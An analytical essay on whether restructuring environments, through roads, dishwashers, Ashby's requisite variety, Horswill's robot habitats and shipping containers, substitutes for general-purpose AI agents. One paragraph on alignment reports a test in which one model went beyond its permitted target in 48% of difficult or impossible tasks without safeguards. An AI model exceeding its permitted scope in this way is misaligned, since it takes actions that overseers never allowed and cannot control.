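# Does restructuring environments for machines reduce the need for general-purpose agents?

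## Two ways to automate a task

Engineers can automate a task in two ways. They can try to give a machine more of the abilities a person brings to the job, such as dexterity or judgement. Or they can restructure the environment, which means changing the machine's physical or digital surroundings so that a simpler machine is good enough. AI companies are mostly pursuing the first approach. They want a machine that can do many kinds of task in places nobody has prepared for it. How much need is there for such a machine if people can keep changing the places instead?

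In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used car windscreens to show how much the surroundings matter. Robots install windscreens on the assembly line in modern car plants, while companies that replace broken windscreens employ people. The glass is much the same, but the repairer has to remove the broken pane, prepare the frame and fit a new pane. Autor judged that this took far more adjustment on the spot than any robot of the time could manage. The assembly-line robot hardly has to adjust, because engineers have arranged for each car to arrive in the same way as the last.

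### Polanyi's paradox and two ways round it

Autor's explanation starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark: "We can know more than we can tell." Polanyi's example was driving, a skill that studying the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Autor calls the gap between what people can do and what they can explain Polanyi's paradox. It hinders automation because, in conventional programming, a programmer has to understand every step of a task and write it down. The resulting program cannot handle cases the programmer left out. This approach works well for payroll, alphabetical sorting and physical movements repeated in an unchanging place. Economists call such tasks routine, meaning that someone can write out the whole rule, so organising a closet is not routine even if it is dull.

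According to Autor, engineers had found two ways to automate tasks whose rules nobody could state. One, which he called environmental control, "bows to" the paradox. Engineers give up on capturing the human skill and rearrange the setting so that the task no longer requires it. His examples include the assembly line, Kiva Systems' warehouse robots and Google's experimental driverless car. Roads are an older example, so familiar that people rarely notice it. Cars are powerful and reliable, but they work properly only on smooth paved surfaces, which almost never occur in nature, so people levelled the ground and covered it with asphalt. Autor cites an estimate that roads, car parks and similar surfaces cover 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 United States, roughly the area of Ohio.

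The road is a slightly loose example of automation, since a person still steers the car. The asphalt replaces the ability to cross rough ground, which legs have and wheels mostly lack. But the road does show how large a restructuring can get, and how easily people credit the machine with an achievement that depends partly on the road.

The other way to get around the paradox is machine learning, in which engineers supply examples of a task done well and a statistical procedure infers from them how to do it. Autor gives the example of recognising a chair. If a programmer defines a chair by its legs, arms, seat and back, the program will miss every chair that lacks one of them, but a looser definition will let in tables. A learning system instead uses a large collection of labelled pictures, so nobody has to define a chair.

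In 2014 Autor called the machine learning tools of the day inconsistent, "uncannily accurate at times" but mostly so-so. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, had offered Toronto as an answer in the category of US cities, and a Google project had needed 16,000 processors to pick out cats in online videos. His deeper doubt was that a system that knows only what chairs look like may be unable to tell whether an object is made for sitting on. It might mistake a traffic cone for a chair, which a person would rule out by thinking about human anatomy. Some computer scientists expected more data and computing power to bring machine learning up to human ability or past it. Others suspected that it would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

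Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, had described the same two options in 1960. "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism," he wrote. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) brought renewed attention to Simon's somewhat neglected paper and illustrates the options with the crossing of North America. The early western explorers relied on the human body, which can walk and climb over almost anything. Once enough people wanted to go west, railway companies laid tracks so that a fast but inflexible machine could do the work. Between Simon's paper and Autor's in 2014, the option of adapting the environment changed little, while adapting the machine went from writing programs by hand to building programs that learn. Most developments since 2014 have also been in adapting the machine.

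### The dishwasher and the enveloped world

Autor treated environmental control as something engineers do in particular places. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) made the broader claim that the whole world was becoming suited to limited machines. He thought AI research had succeeded astoundingly as engineering, which tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, but was "a dismal disappointment" as cognitive science, which tries to produce intelligence itself. He attributed the success to people adapting the world to inflexible minds while researchers failed to build flexible ones. If driverless vehicles and drones were getting around more easily, he argued, it was because their surroundings had come to suit them.

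He took the term from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. More broadly, an envelope is any bounded space, physical or digital, within which a machine is meant to work, and enveloping is fitting the world to such machines. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) gives the dishwasher as an example. Manufacturers build an envelope, in this case a waterproof box that opens, around a very simple machine, instead of building a droid to stand at the sink and handle plates as a person would. Floridi doesn't dwell on it, but somebody still has to load and empty the box. The dishwasher does the scrubbing but leaves the household most of the handling of odd-shaped objects, which is arguably the harder part for a machine.

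Floridi argues that enveloping was once confined to appliances and factories but had spread everywhere by 2011. *Enveloping the World* gives the examples of financial markets and online commerce, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs can decide and act within fractions of a second. His claim is plausible, but he argued it from examples in a six-page editorial and a conference abstract, and did not try to measure how much of any machine's success came from its surroundings.

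Floridi warned that technologies that depend on a fitted environment may end up shaping it, and that people may have to adjust to the machines because nothing else works as well, or at all. A household that chooses plates because they are dishwasher-safe has made a small adjustment of this kind. Floridi hoped that noticing enveloping would let people refuse its worst distortions and knowingly tolerate minor or temporary ones. He did not conclude that they should resist it in general.

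Floridi also wrote in his 2019 paper that the more sophisticated a machine's abilities, the less enveloping it needs, so designers are looking for a balance between the two. Much of the later argument depends on this claim. A driverless shuttle seemed plausible to him in an airport, which is a controlled place, but not as a replacement for his village's school bus, whose driver copes with snow and with roads that have no satellite coverage. He also discussed TEO, a robot built by a team at Carlos III University of Madrid. It was 1.8 metres tall, weighed about 80 kilograms, and could climb stairs, open doors and iron shirts if someone put the shirt on the board. Floridi strongly doubted that homes would fill with such robots. He expected the balance to settle on boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and give out ironed ones.

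### What makes an agent general-purpose

TEO and the dishwasher are towards opposite ends of a scale of generality. A narrow machine does one task, or a small family of tasks, in known conditions. A general-purpose agent is a machine or program that can pursue many kinds of task in settings that nobody has prepared for it. Few real machines fit either description perfectly, so it is more useful to treat generality as a matter of degree.

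An agent's generality can vary in the range of tasks it can do, the range of settings in which it can do them, and how long it can work without supervision. A system can be general in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a program that writes contracts, poems and spreadsheets may be useless outside a chat window, and a robot that can vacuum any floor in any house may do nothing else. People do well on all three, and Simon's description of human workers, which Langlois quotes, is still a fair benchmark: a flexible problem-solving brain with adaptable senses and hands, and legs to carry the whole system wherever someone needs it, "on rough terrain as well as smooth".

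Running time is a poor measure of the length of work a machine can do, since a dishwasher runs for an hour with nobody watching. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses a better measure, the time people take to do the same work. It paid people to do a set of tasks and took the average time of those who succeeded as the length of each task. It then gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025, with no time limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it doubled about every seven months. Most employers would want a success rate well above 50% before accepting work without checking it. The time horizon also covers only one dimension of generality, and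 only in software work.

Autor and Floridi first made their arguments when AI was far weaker than it is now. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that AI reverses the strengths and weaknesses of earlier computing. Older programs executed rules faultlessly but could not acquire tacit knowledge. The new systems acquire it remarkably well by learning from examples, though in early 2024 he still found them untrustworthy with facts and numbers. Their ability to acquire tacit knowledge removes a premise of the 2014 argument, in which controlling the environment was attractive largely because the alternative worked so poorly.

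Floridi (2022) changed his position much less in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. He still held that the success of digital technology depended largely on an enveloped world, and he called true AI "utterly implausible". That verdict is about whether machines understand anything, which matters little here, because an agent that copes with an unprepared setting reduces the need to prepare it whether or not it understands. Floridi could reasonably reply that today's general agents are themselves a product of enveloping, since language models learned from a huge amount of digital text, which exists because people spent decades putting their affairs into machine-readable form. That seems right as history, but it does not follow that each new task will need its own envelope.

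By late 2026 general agents can operate ordinary software through the screens and menus that people use, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's announcement of one such model, *GPT‑6 Astra*, includes an outside tester's judgement that the model is a step change in the ability to handle novel environments. These abilities are limited to computers and are not enough by themselves to replace a damaged car's windscreen. But they make it much harder to assume, as one reasonably could in 2014, that people must make an irregular task regular before they can automate it.

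Greater ability also brings alignment into the comparison. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and the people it affects intend. A highly capable system can still pursue goals that nobody wanted it to have, or reach the right goal by means that nobody would have allowed. OpenAI tested for the second problem by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

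### Substitution, cost and risk

Whether restructuring can substitute for generality is partly an engineering question, and the windscreen example offers evidence on both sides. The car plant no longer needed an adaptable worker to handle the windscreen, but one was needed again when the glass broke. Langlois thinks this is the usual pattern. In his view, variation never disappears, and a designer can at most shift it to flexible people who deal with it. If he is right, an assessment of any restructured system should look at how much irregular work remains and who or what does it.

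Restructuring may not make economic sense even where it is technically possible. Simon's argument on this point holds up better than later ones because it never assumed that AI would be weak. In 1960 he predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations within 25 years, but he still expected costs to determine which jobs went to machines and which to people. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation. The share of bookkeepers among employees should then fall and the share of stenographers should rise, even though the computer is better at both jobs. Langlois concludes that building machines that do one thing superbly will continue to make economic sense, whatever the limits of AI turn out to be. But he is comparing machines with people, and it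 is less clear that the argument applies to a choice between a narrow machine in a rebuilt setting and a general agent whose developer can spread the cost of building it over thousands of different jobs.

The cheaper option is not necessarily the safer one. A dishwasher can do little harm outside its box, however its controller fails, while an agent with free access to somebody's computer can do a lot. But a rebuilt environment often makes many machines depend on the same thing. A fault there can stop all of them at once, and whoever controls it has power over everyone who uses them.

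## How a changed environment lowers what a machine must do

Suppose a robot gripper has to pick up any of 1,000 different objects, each lying in any of eight orientations. If all 8,000 cases are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 13 yes-or-no answers, or 13 bits. If every object is instead packed into one of two sizes of box, and the boxes always arrive the same way round, the gripper only has to distinguish large from small, which takes one bit. The packing removes about 12 bits from the task without any improvement to the gripper's camera, hand or software.

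### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used a game to show how much a controller must be able to do to hold something steady. One player, D, represents the disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other player, R, is the regulator, which sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and R tries to keep the outcome the same whatever D does. Ashby left out tables that make R's job too easy, keeping only those in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In these tables, a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

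One of Ashby's tables has nine rows, one for each disturbance, and three columns, one for each response available to the regulator, R. No outcome appears twice in the same column. R can get the same outcome for three rows by using a different column each time, but at the fourth row it has to reuse a column, which produces a different outcome. With nine disturbances, R can therefore never get fewer than three distinct outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its responses allows.

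Ashby also gave a version for possibilities that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits it takes to identify which possibility has occurred:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

Here D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. The rule against repeats becomes the assumption that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The formula describes the best case, in which the disturbance completely determines the response. Randomness in the response increases H(R) without helping to control the outcome, and Ashby's fuller version of the formula subtracts it from H(R).

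Real surroundings often break the rule against repeats, because many disturbances make no difference even if the regulator does nothing. Ashby allowed for this with a further term, K, for the variety that the surroundings block by themselves. Rearranging the formula then gives the least variety of response that a regulator can get by with:

H(R) ≥ H(D) − K − H(E)

So a designer can use a simpler machine by reducing the disturbances, letting the surroundings absorb more of them, or accepting a wider range of outcomes. Ashby contrasted a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell turns blows and bites into much the same harmless event, an effect represented by K. The fencer wears no armour and has to watch for and parry every thrust, which requires a large H(R).

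A controller can have less variety than the disturbances it faces. People often quote the law in a stronger form that rules this out, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, points out that this form ignores K and is false in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet that is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite complex surroundings. A complicated world therefore doesn't necessarily need an equally complicated machine, because the machine's task depends on how much of the complication reaches it and affects the result.

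Ashby stressed that the law is a theorem about tables, which no experiment or invention can overturn, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a real job fits the table. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) identifies the way disturbances are counted as the key assumption in practical uses. The gripper's count, for example, depends on what is included. A suction cup that lifts anything with a flat top faces far fewer than 8,000 cases, while crushed corners and wet cardboard would add more. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) also objects that the law ignores scale. Ashby's method counts one bit for whether a single label is loose and one bit for whether the whole warehouse has power.

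Bits are also a poor guide to difficulty. Judging whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour can be hard, yet the answer is a single bit. Because entropy is an average, it can also understate the hard part of a job. If half of the gripper's picks were one popular object in one orientation, and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 7,999 cases, the entropy would fall from 13 bits to about 7.5, but the gripper would still have to handle all 8,000 cases or pass some of them on.

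### Variety removed and variety moved

In the example of the two boxes, the packer now has to deal with the 12 bits of variety removed from the gripper's task. The packer has to pick up all of the same 1,000 objects, in the same eight orientations. About ten of the original 13 bits specify which object it is, and three specify how it is lying. If the packer is a robot, its engineers now have the problem that the gripper's engineers got rid of. Whoever opens the box at the other end of the journey also has to deal with the variety.

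Moving variety to another step can still be worthwhile. If an awkward object is packed in a standard box that is transferred ten times, a capable agent has to handle the object only at packing and unpacking, and simple machines can do the ten transfers. Shipping containers work this way.

Other changes remove variety altogether. If the objects come out of a mould, the mould fixes each one's position exactly, and their orientation becomes uncertain only because someone tips them into a bin. A factory that puts them straight into trays avoids those three bits of uncertainty. Similarly, if a company sells 1,000 products to customers who would be just as happy with 100, dropping the other 900 removes more than three bits from every pick.

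Factories can sometimes sort jumbled parts without a machine that identifies each part's orientation. They use shaped tracks that let a part pass only if it is the right way up and drop the others back for another pass. The shape of the metal is enough to separate them, which makes the track another case of Ashby's K.

Langlois's view that variation never disappears is therefore too strong. Variety that somebody wants does remain, because customers who order 1,000 different things have to receive 1,000 different things, but differences that serve nobody can disappear. To find out which kind a restructuring has dealt with, one has to follow the object from manufacture to use and count the places where a person or machine still has to tell the cases apart.

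### Five changes and how they fail

In another of Ashby's examples, a press photographer has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting, so the camera needs at least twenty settings. A passport photo booth has a fixed stool, lamp and backdrop, so one setting is enough. Because the booth reduces the variety of inputs, its camera doesn't need to measure distance or light. This kind of change fails when an input falls outside the narrower range. For example, a toddler who can't sit up on the stool gets a bad picture, and a camera that takes no measurements can't detect the problem.

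**Marks that replace perception** make variety easier to read without reducing it. A regulator's responses are useful only if they depend on what is happening. Ashby mentions a railway signalman in fog, who has all his usual levers but often can't find out where the trains are. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where sterility is invisible. By convention, staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin, so they don't have to check it for germs. Similarly, barcodes identify goods, floor markers show a warehouse robot its position, and digital maps supply part of what a driverless car would otherwise have to work out from its sensors. But a mark can be wrong, and if somebody puts a used depressor back into a wrapper, staff will treat it as clean.

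A fence around an industrial robot keeps out people and other surprises, so engineers can build the robot without the ability to detect a person, predict where the person will walk or limit its own force. The fence protects people very well until a technician goes inside to clear a jam. The robot may then have no other safeguard, because engineers relied on the fence when they left those abilities out. They therefore often fit the gate with a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens, which gives it a crude way to detect people where they are expected to enter.

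With a **standard interface**, objects need to be alike only at the point of contact. A container can hold almost anything, but the crane has to grip only its corner fittings. One response works for many disturbances, so K is large, and the crane doesn't need to be able to find a safe grip on an unfamiliar object. Similarly, a program that uses a software protocol doesn't have to interpret the layout of every other program it exchanges data with. The interface can fail when fittings are damaged or objects don't follow the standard. It can also hide a difference that matters, since two containers may have identical fittings although one has nearly all its weight at one end.

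**Making results easy to check** lets a machine find the right action by trial and error, even when it doesn't reduce the variety. The selector in a telephone exchange of Ashby's day tested each line in turn, received a signal of "engaged" or "disengaged", and stopped at the first disengaged line, so it needed no advance information about the traffic. Ashby generalised this into a recipe for a regulator: build a part that keeps changing at random while a test fails and stays put once the test passes. Such a regulator is easy to design, but its path is unpredictable and it can be slow. One of his exercises is to find one card in a shuffled pack of 52. On average, going through the pack in order takes 26.5 looks, while putting each wrong card back and reshuffling takes 52.

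If a reliable test is easy to run, a machine can keep trying until an attempt passes, so it doesn't need the judgement to be right first time. This works only if failed attempts are harmless, which rules it out for most surgery, and if the test measures what people want. A program can pass every test its programmers wrote and still fail in a way they didn't think to test for.

### Facts a machine can rely on

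Each of these changes gives a machine some fact about its surroundings to rely on. Designers often don't know which facts their machines rely on, because nobody records them, in the program or elsewhere. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995) proposes a way to find out. It defines an agent's habitat as the set of environments in which the agent works, and analyses the habitat of Polly, a robot that gave simple tours of the AI laboratory at MIT.

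To avoid obstacles, Polly had to turn towards the side with more free floor. Using one camera, it started at the bottom of the picture and went up each column of pixels until it reached something with texture. A tall stretch of blank carpet meant plenty of room in that direction. A cheap personal computer of the time could run this procedure fast enough to steer by. A common general method would have used two cameras, matched features between the two pictures, calculated how far away everything was and projected the result onto the floor. That takes a lot of computing, and the carpet in this laboratory was too plain to have features to match.

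Horswill derived the simple method from the general one in steps, with a condition attached to each:

- Polly only compares left with right, so it needs no distances in metres. Any measure that increases with distance will do.
- If every object rests on the floor, the height at which it meets the floor in the picture is such a measure.
- If the carpet is plain and the objects are not, a texture detector can replace an obstacle detector.

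He treated Polly's route-finding in the same way. The laboratory's corridors formed a four-by-two grid of intersections, so Polly needed no route planner. It could head north if its destination lay to the north, and do the same for the other directions. It didn't have to store its current heading in memory either, because its heading was simply the direction it was facing.

The conditions are useful for predicting failures. On a patterned carpet the texture detector would stop working, but the height measure would survive, and a colour detector might take over if the carpet had a distinctive colour. A table whose top sticks out beyond its legs would be worse, since the part that Polly hits first doesn't touch the floor. In Horswill's notation, if engineers derive a simplified mechanism s from a general one g by relying on facts C₁ to Cₙ, then

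habitat(s) ⊇ habitat(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

In words, the simplified machine works at least wherever the general one works and all the facts hold.

The general method also had a hidden condition. On a carpet with no features, the two-camera system could work only if its designer added the assumption that blank areas are flat, which is true of office floors but false at the edge of a smooth drop. Horswill concluded that truly general systems are extremely rare and that people should be careful about claims of generality, since designers may unconsciously choose test data that suit their assumptions. Learning doesn't remove this dependence on the environment. Alterman and Zito-Wolf's *Agents Habitats and Routine Behavior* describes agents that build up routines from experience and so form a habitat, outside which they perform worse. A successful demonstration of a general-purpose agent therefore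 doesn't show how much of the success depended on where people tested it.

### Making the facts true and keeping them true

Horswill found facts that already held in Polly's environment, such as the MIT carpet, whereas restructuring an environment means making such facts hold. Hammond and Converse drew this distinction in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991), in reply to research on agents that learn. Most of that research assumed that an agent exploits the regularities it happens to find. An agent that stays in one place for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. Hammond had already outlined several classes of stability in *Learning and Enforcement* (1990), with strategies for increasing each and the trade-offs involved. Hammond and Converse developed the idea further with Grass in *The Stabilization of Environments* (1995).

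In everyday life, people restock the pantry before it is empty and put the hammer back where it belongs. Agre and Horswill mention a torch kept in the car. As long as its owner returns it to the same place and keeps the batteries fresh, a breakdown at night requires no planning. The owner keeps up a small, never-ending routine to avoid the occasional hard problem of finding light on a dark road.

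Agre and Horswill took the idea much further with Toast, a program that simulates a cook in a busy breakfast kitchen. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, laid the table and cleaned up, switching between jobs while the butter melted or the bread browned. It had no plan and no memory of what it had already done. It mostly looked things up in a table. The only possible next step for a whole egg is to break it, and a broken egg has to be beaten. If a step calls for a spoon and the spoon is dirty, Toast washes it.

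This works because ingredients in the kitchen go through their stages in a fixed order, and washing returns any tool to its starting state. In one version, eggs on the counter or in the pan belong to a current order and eggs in the refrigerator do not, so an egg's position records information that the program would otherwise have to store. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) likewise discusses arrangements that simplify choice, simplify perception or save internal computation. Some actions serve only these purposes, such as setting out the right number of eggs before cooking.

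If somebody left a spare egg on that counter, Toast would presumably cook it. More broadly, Agre and Horswill acknowledge that their analysis assumes people use objects in customary ways. But people improvise when the usual tools fail, for example by opening a lid with the handle of a spoon. Toast also worked in a simulated kitchen, where an action changed only the objects it was supposed to change. Its success is good evidence that an orderly setting can replace planning and memory, but weak evidence about how often real kitchens are orderly enough.

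The upkeep takes just as much work when there is less need for it. Agre and Horswill point out that if a hospital briefly had no patients, its staff would go on washing their hands and disinfecting the bathrooms. These routines replace monitoring each patient's infections and treating the ones that become severe, which would take much more judgement. So besides removing variety or moving it to someone else, people can exchange irregular work for regular work. This exchange suits automation because narrow machines do regular work best, although somebody still has to notice when the routine has lapsed.

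Designers can also automate the restructuring. *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection* (Sipper, 2001) describes three simple experiments that used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, to adapt an environment to a simulated robot. Researchers normally use such methods to adapt the robot.

### When the machine becomes unnecessary

Making a task easy enough for a simple machine may also make it easy for a person. The usual example is IBM's Proprinter, a dot-matrix printer from the mid-1980s. As engineers tell it, IBM redesigned the printer so that robots could assemble it, using fewer parts that snapped together without screws. The new design was reportedly so easy to assemble by hand that robots offered little improvement. This anecdote can't show how often that happens.

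The mechanism is still plausible. To fasten a screw, a worker or robot has to pick it up, line it up with the hole, start the thread and tighten it by the right amount. A snap fitting removes most of that work for either, and a part that the designers eliminate needs no assembly. Some of the difficulty moves to the toolmaker, because a moulded part with built-in clips has a more complicated shape than a plain one. But the toolmaker solves that problem once for a very large number of printers.

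The anecdote also suggests a way to check claims about automation. If a factory redesigns its product, installs robots and finds that assembly takes half as long, some or all of the saving may come from the redesign. To find out what the robots contributed, the factory would have to compare them with people assembling the new product, because the old one was harder to assemble.

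## Shipping containers and automated ports

Unlike the Proprinter story, the history of container ports lets researchers compare what a standard container achieved with ordinary machines and what automation added once containers were in use everywhere. Shipping companies redesigned the way cargo travelled in the 1950s and 1960s, but people went on driving the cranes. The first automated container terminal opened only in 1993, in Rotterdam.

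### From loose cargo to one box

Before containers, general cargo travelled in separate barrels, sacks and crates. Gangs of dockworkers moved each item from a lorry or train onto the ship, and another gang unloaded it at the other end. The items differed in shape, weight and fragility, so dockworkers constantly had to judge how to grip them and where to put them. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) describes cargo handling after the Second World War as almost as labour-intensive as it had been at the start of the Victorian age. A ship often spent two-thirds of its productive time in port.

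Ports also accounted for the largest share of the expense. In one 1964 estimate of the cost of sending a lorryload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, port costs made up 49% of the total and the ocean crossing 24%.

Railway companies in the United States, Britain and France experimented before the war with sealed boxes of various shapes and sizes, but they had no specialised cranes to lift the boxes, and dockworkers' unions resisted the change. The breakthrough came from Malcom McLean, a trucking entrepreneur from North Carolina who was worried about congested highways and wanted to send goods along the coast by sea without unpacking them. On 26 April 1956 his converted tanker, the Ideal-X, left Port Newark for Houston with 58 containers on a reinforced deck.

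McLean's first voyage used a ship and cranes designed for other purposes. The first crane designed for containers started work on 9 January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, which was more than 40 times what a longshore gang averaged.

A driver operated the crane, which had no machine intelligence. It achieved so much because the load had become so easy to handle. A modern container has a hollow steel fitting at each corner. The crane lowers a frame onto the top of the box, and pins on the frame lock into the four upper fittings. The corners also carry the weight of other containers, so boxes can go into tall stacks whatever they contain.

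Standardizing the shipping container took longer than inventing it. Early operators chose sizes to suit their own routes. Some used 35-foot containers, the longest that US highways allowed, while others preferred much smaller ones that forklifts could move. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board settled on boxes 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and subsidized the construction of container ships only if they were designed for these sizes. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the same lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller sizes that Europeans wanted, and standards for strength and lifting followed in 1965. Companies could then buy containers and lease them to anyone, because any properly equipped port, train or lorry could handle them.

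Containers also required new cranes and large open yards, which many old harbours had no room for. London and Liverpool, which had handled most of Britain's trade for centuries, lost their dominance to Tilbury and Felixstowe. The consultancy McKinsey compared European shipping in 1965 with 1970–71 and found that a dockworker's output had risen from 1.7 to 30 tons an hour. The journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34. Insurance on that route fell from £0.24 to £0.04 a ton, partly because sealed boxes are harder to steal from.

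Containers removed as many as twelve handlings from a journey. Much less irregular work remained, and it moved inland to packing at the factory and unpacking at the destination. The work probably became easier too, since factory workers pack the same few products every day and have no ship waiting for them. Assembled cars, heavy machinery and some steel products did not fit in the containers of the time, and much food could not be shipped this way until refrigerated containers were available.

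### How much trade the container created

Bernhofen and colleagues tried to quantify the container's importance to the world economy, which the historian Marc Levinson had called impossible in 2006. They used trade figures for 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, divided into about 500 product groups, and searched shipping yearbooks for the year in which each country first handled containers at a port or railway terminal. Of these countries, 122 first did so between 1966 and 1983, and the other 35 had not done so by 1990. Containers are of little use unless both ends of the journey can handle them, so the economists counted a pair of countries as containerised from the later of their two dates, which was 1966 for Britain and the United States and 1971 for Britain and New Zealand.

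Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much one group changed with how much another group changed over the same period. They used it in two ways. One comparison was between pairs of countries that had containerised and pairs that had not. The other was between products, and relied on a 1968 study in which German engineers sorted goods by whether they suited containers. In simplified form, the equation is:

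Δ ln(trade) = β₁ Δcont + β₂ (Δcont × prod) + controls

Here Δ is the change over a period of about five years, cont switches from 0 to 1 when a pair of countries containerises, and prod is 1 for goods that suit containers and 0 for others. The full equation also accounts for effects that arrive in the next two periods, for trade agreements, and for anything that raised or lowered a country's overall trade.

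The estimates of β₁ for trade among 22 rich countries add up to 2.595 over three periods. Because the equation uses logarithms, trade between containerised pairs grew by a factor of e^2.595, or about 13.4, relative to other pairs, a rise of 1,240% over 15 years. The rise was 900% for all 157 countries. The same method gave a rise of 194% for joint membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

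Bernhofen and colleagues treat these very large figures with caution. Countries chose when to adopt containers, so fast-growing trade may have led them to build container ports, rather than the ports increasing trade. The economists checked for this by comparing trade growth before adoption. Across all countries, trade was already growing faster between pairs that were about to containerise than between other pairs. Among rich countries, there was no such difference in the main version of the test, but in some alternative versions trade between future adopters had been growing more slowly.

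The equation gives another reason for doubt. β₂ captures the extra effect on goods that suit containers, so β₁ is the estimated effect on goods that don't. Taken literally, the 1,240% means that containers multiplied trade even in goods that engineers had judged unsuitable for them. Some increase is plausible, since better ports and railways help all cargo and some of those goods did later travel in containers, but a thirteenfold increase is hard to believe. Something else was probably also increasing trade between these countries at the time.

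The comparison between products is more credible. Among the rich countries, trade in goods that suited containers grew 17.4% more than trade in other goods, all within the first five years. A political thaw between two countries, for example, would tend to raise their trade in both kinds of goods, so the comparison would cancel out most of its effect. An alternative explanation would need a cause that favoured only the goods that suited containers, at about the time containers arrived. Trade in the two kinds of goods had also been growing at similar rates beforehand. For all 157 countries, the difference was about 14% and took longer to appear.

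The smaller figure leaves out any effect the container had on all goods alike, so it may well understate the total effect. It also depends on how goods are classified. When Bernhofen and colleagues refined the German list with 2003 US data on which goods were shipped in containers, the estimated difference after ten years rose to 85%, although in that version trade in the suitable goods may already have been growing faster than trade in other goods before adoption. The evidence supports a substantial effect on trade in goods that fit in containers, but not the claim that containers multiplied trade by thirteen.

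Few people at the time expected containers to have even a substantial effect. Researchers in the 1960s mostly assumed that existing trade would continue as before and gradually move into boxes. One economist studying the New York region in the late 1950s thought its clothing industry would be unaffected because transport costs mattered little to it. Forecasters who reason this way treat a restructured environment as a cheaper way to do the same work and overlook the new work that people will find for it.

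### Automating the terminal

By the 1990s a container terminal looked like a good place for robots. The boxes came in a few sizes with identical fittings, and the operator could level the ground and fence it off. The work also divided into a few steps: a quay crane lifted a box off the ship, a vehicle carried it to the yard, and a yard crane stacked it to await a lorry, train or another ship.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, reviewed the results of automation in *Container Port Automation* (2021). According to a summary in the shipping magazine Hansa, the report counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. Most of the automated equipment was in the yard. Only a few terminals had automated the transport between quay and yard, and none had fully automated its quay cranes. It found that automated ports were "generally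 not more productive than their conventional counterparts", and that a port's size, location and organisation mattered more.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reached a similarly mixed view in *Port Infrastructure* (2024). It found too few studies and too little performance data to draw broad conclusions, so it relied mainly on interviews with 34 stakeholders, including port authorities, terminal operators and unions. Most said automation could increase capacity and efficiency, for example because automated cranes can stack containers closer together. But two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, which they had not expected. Another operator, which rebuilt its terminal over ten years, said the terminal had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the United States, although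 the new machines broke down more often.

Other figures are mixed, but more of them are unfavourable. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023), in *Container Terminal Automation*, cite a McKinsey study that found productivity 7 to 15% lower at a sample of automated ports. The TraPac terminal in Los Angeles planned for 27 crane moves an hour but at first managed 20, because it had too few vehicles to take the boxes away. The research centre CENIT also found lower productivity in academic and industry data, according to ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency*, though it expects better technology to help. PortNews' *Automation?* reports that dockworkers' organisations commissioned a CENIT study with similar findings, so its sponsors had an interest in the result.

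Most of these figures measure how fast boxes move, not how many each worker moves, and a terminal with fewer workers can be slower but still cheaper to run. Even so, the contrast with the 1960s is large. The container raised dock labour's output almost eighteenfold within about five years, while automation's effect on handling speed is small enough that people disagree about whether it is positive or negative. I think this is mainly because automated cranes have to improve on human drivers who already benefit from the container.

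### What the box left irregular

The corner fittings let a crane handle every container the same way, but each container has its own destination, owner and collection time. Customers want this variety, so no standard fitting can remove it. If a lorry arrives for a container at the bottom of a stack, the crane has to move the ones above it first. Better information about when lorries will arrive would avoid many of these extra moves, but as Knatz and colleagues note, shipping companies, terminals and hauliers share only some of it.

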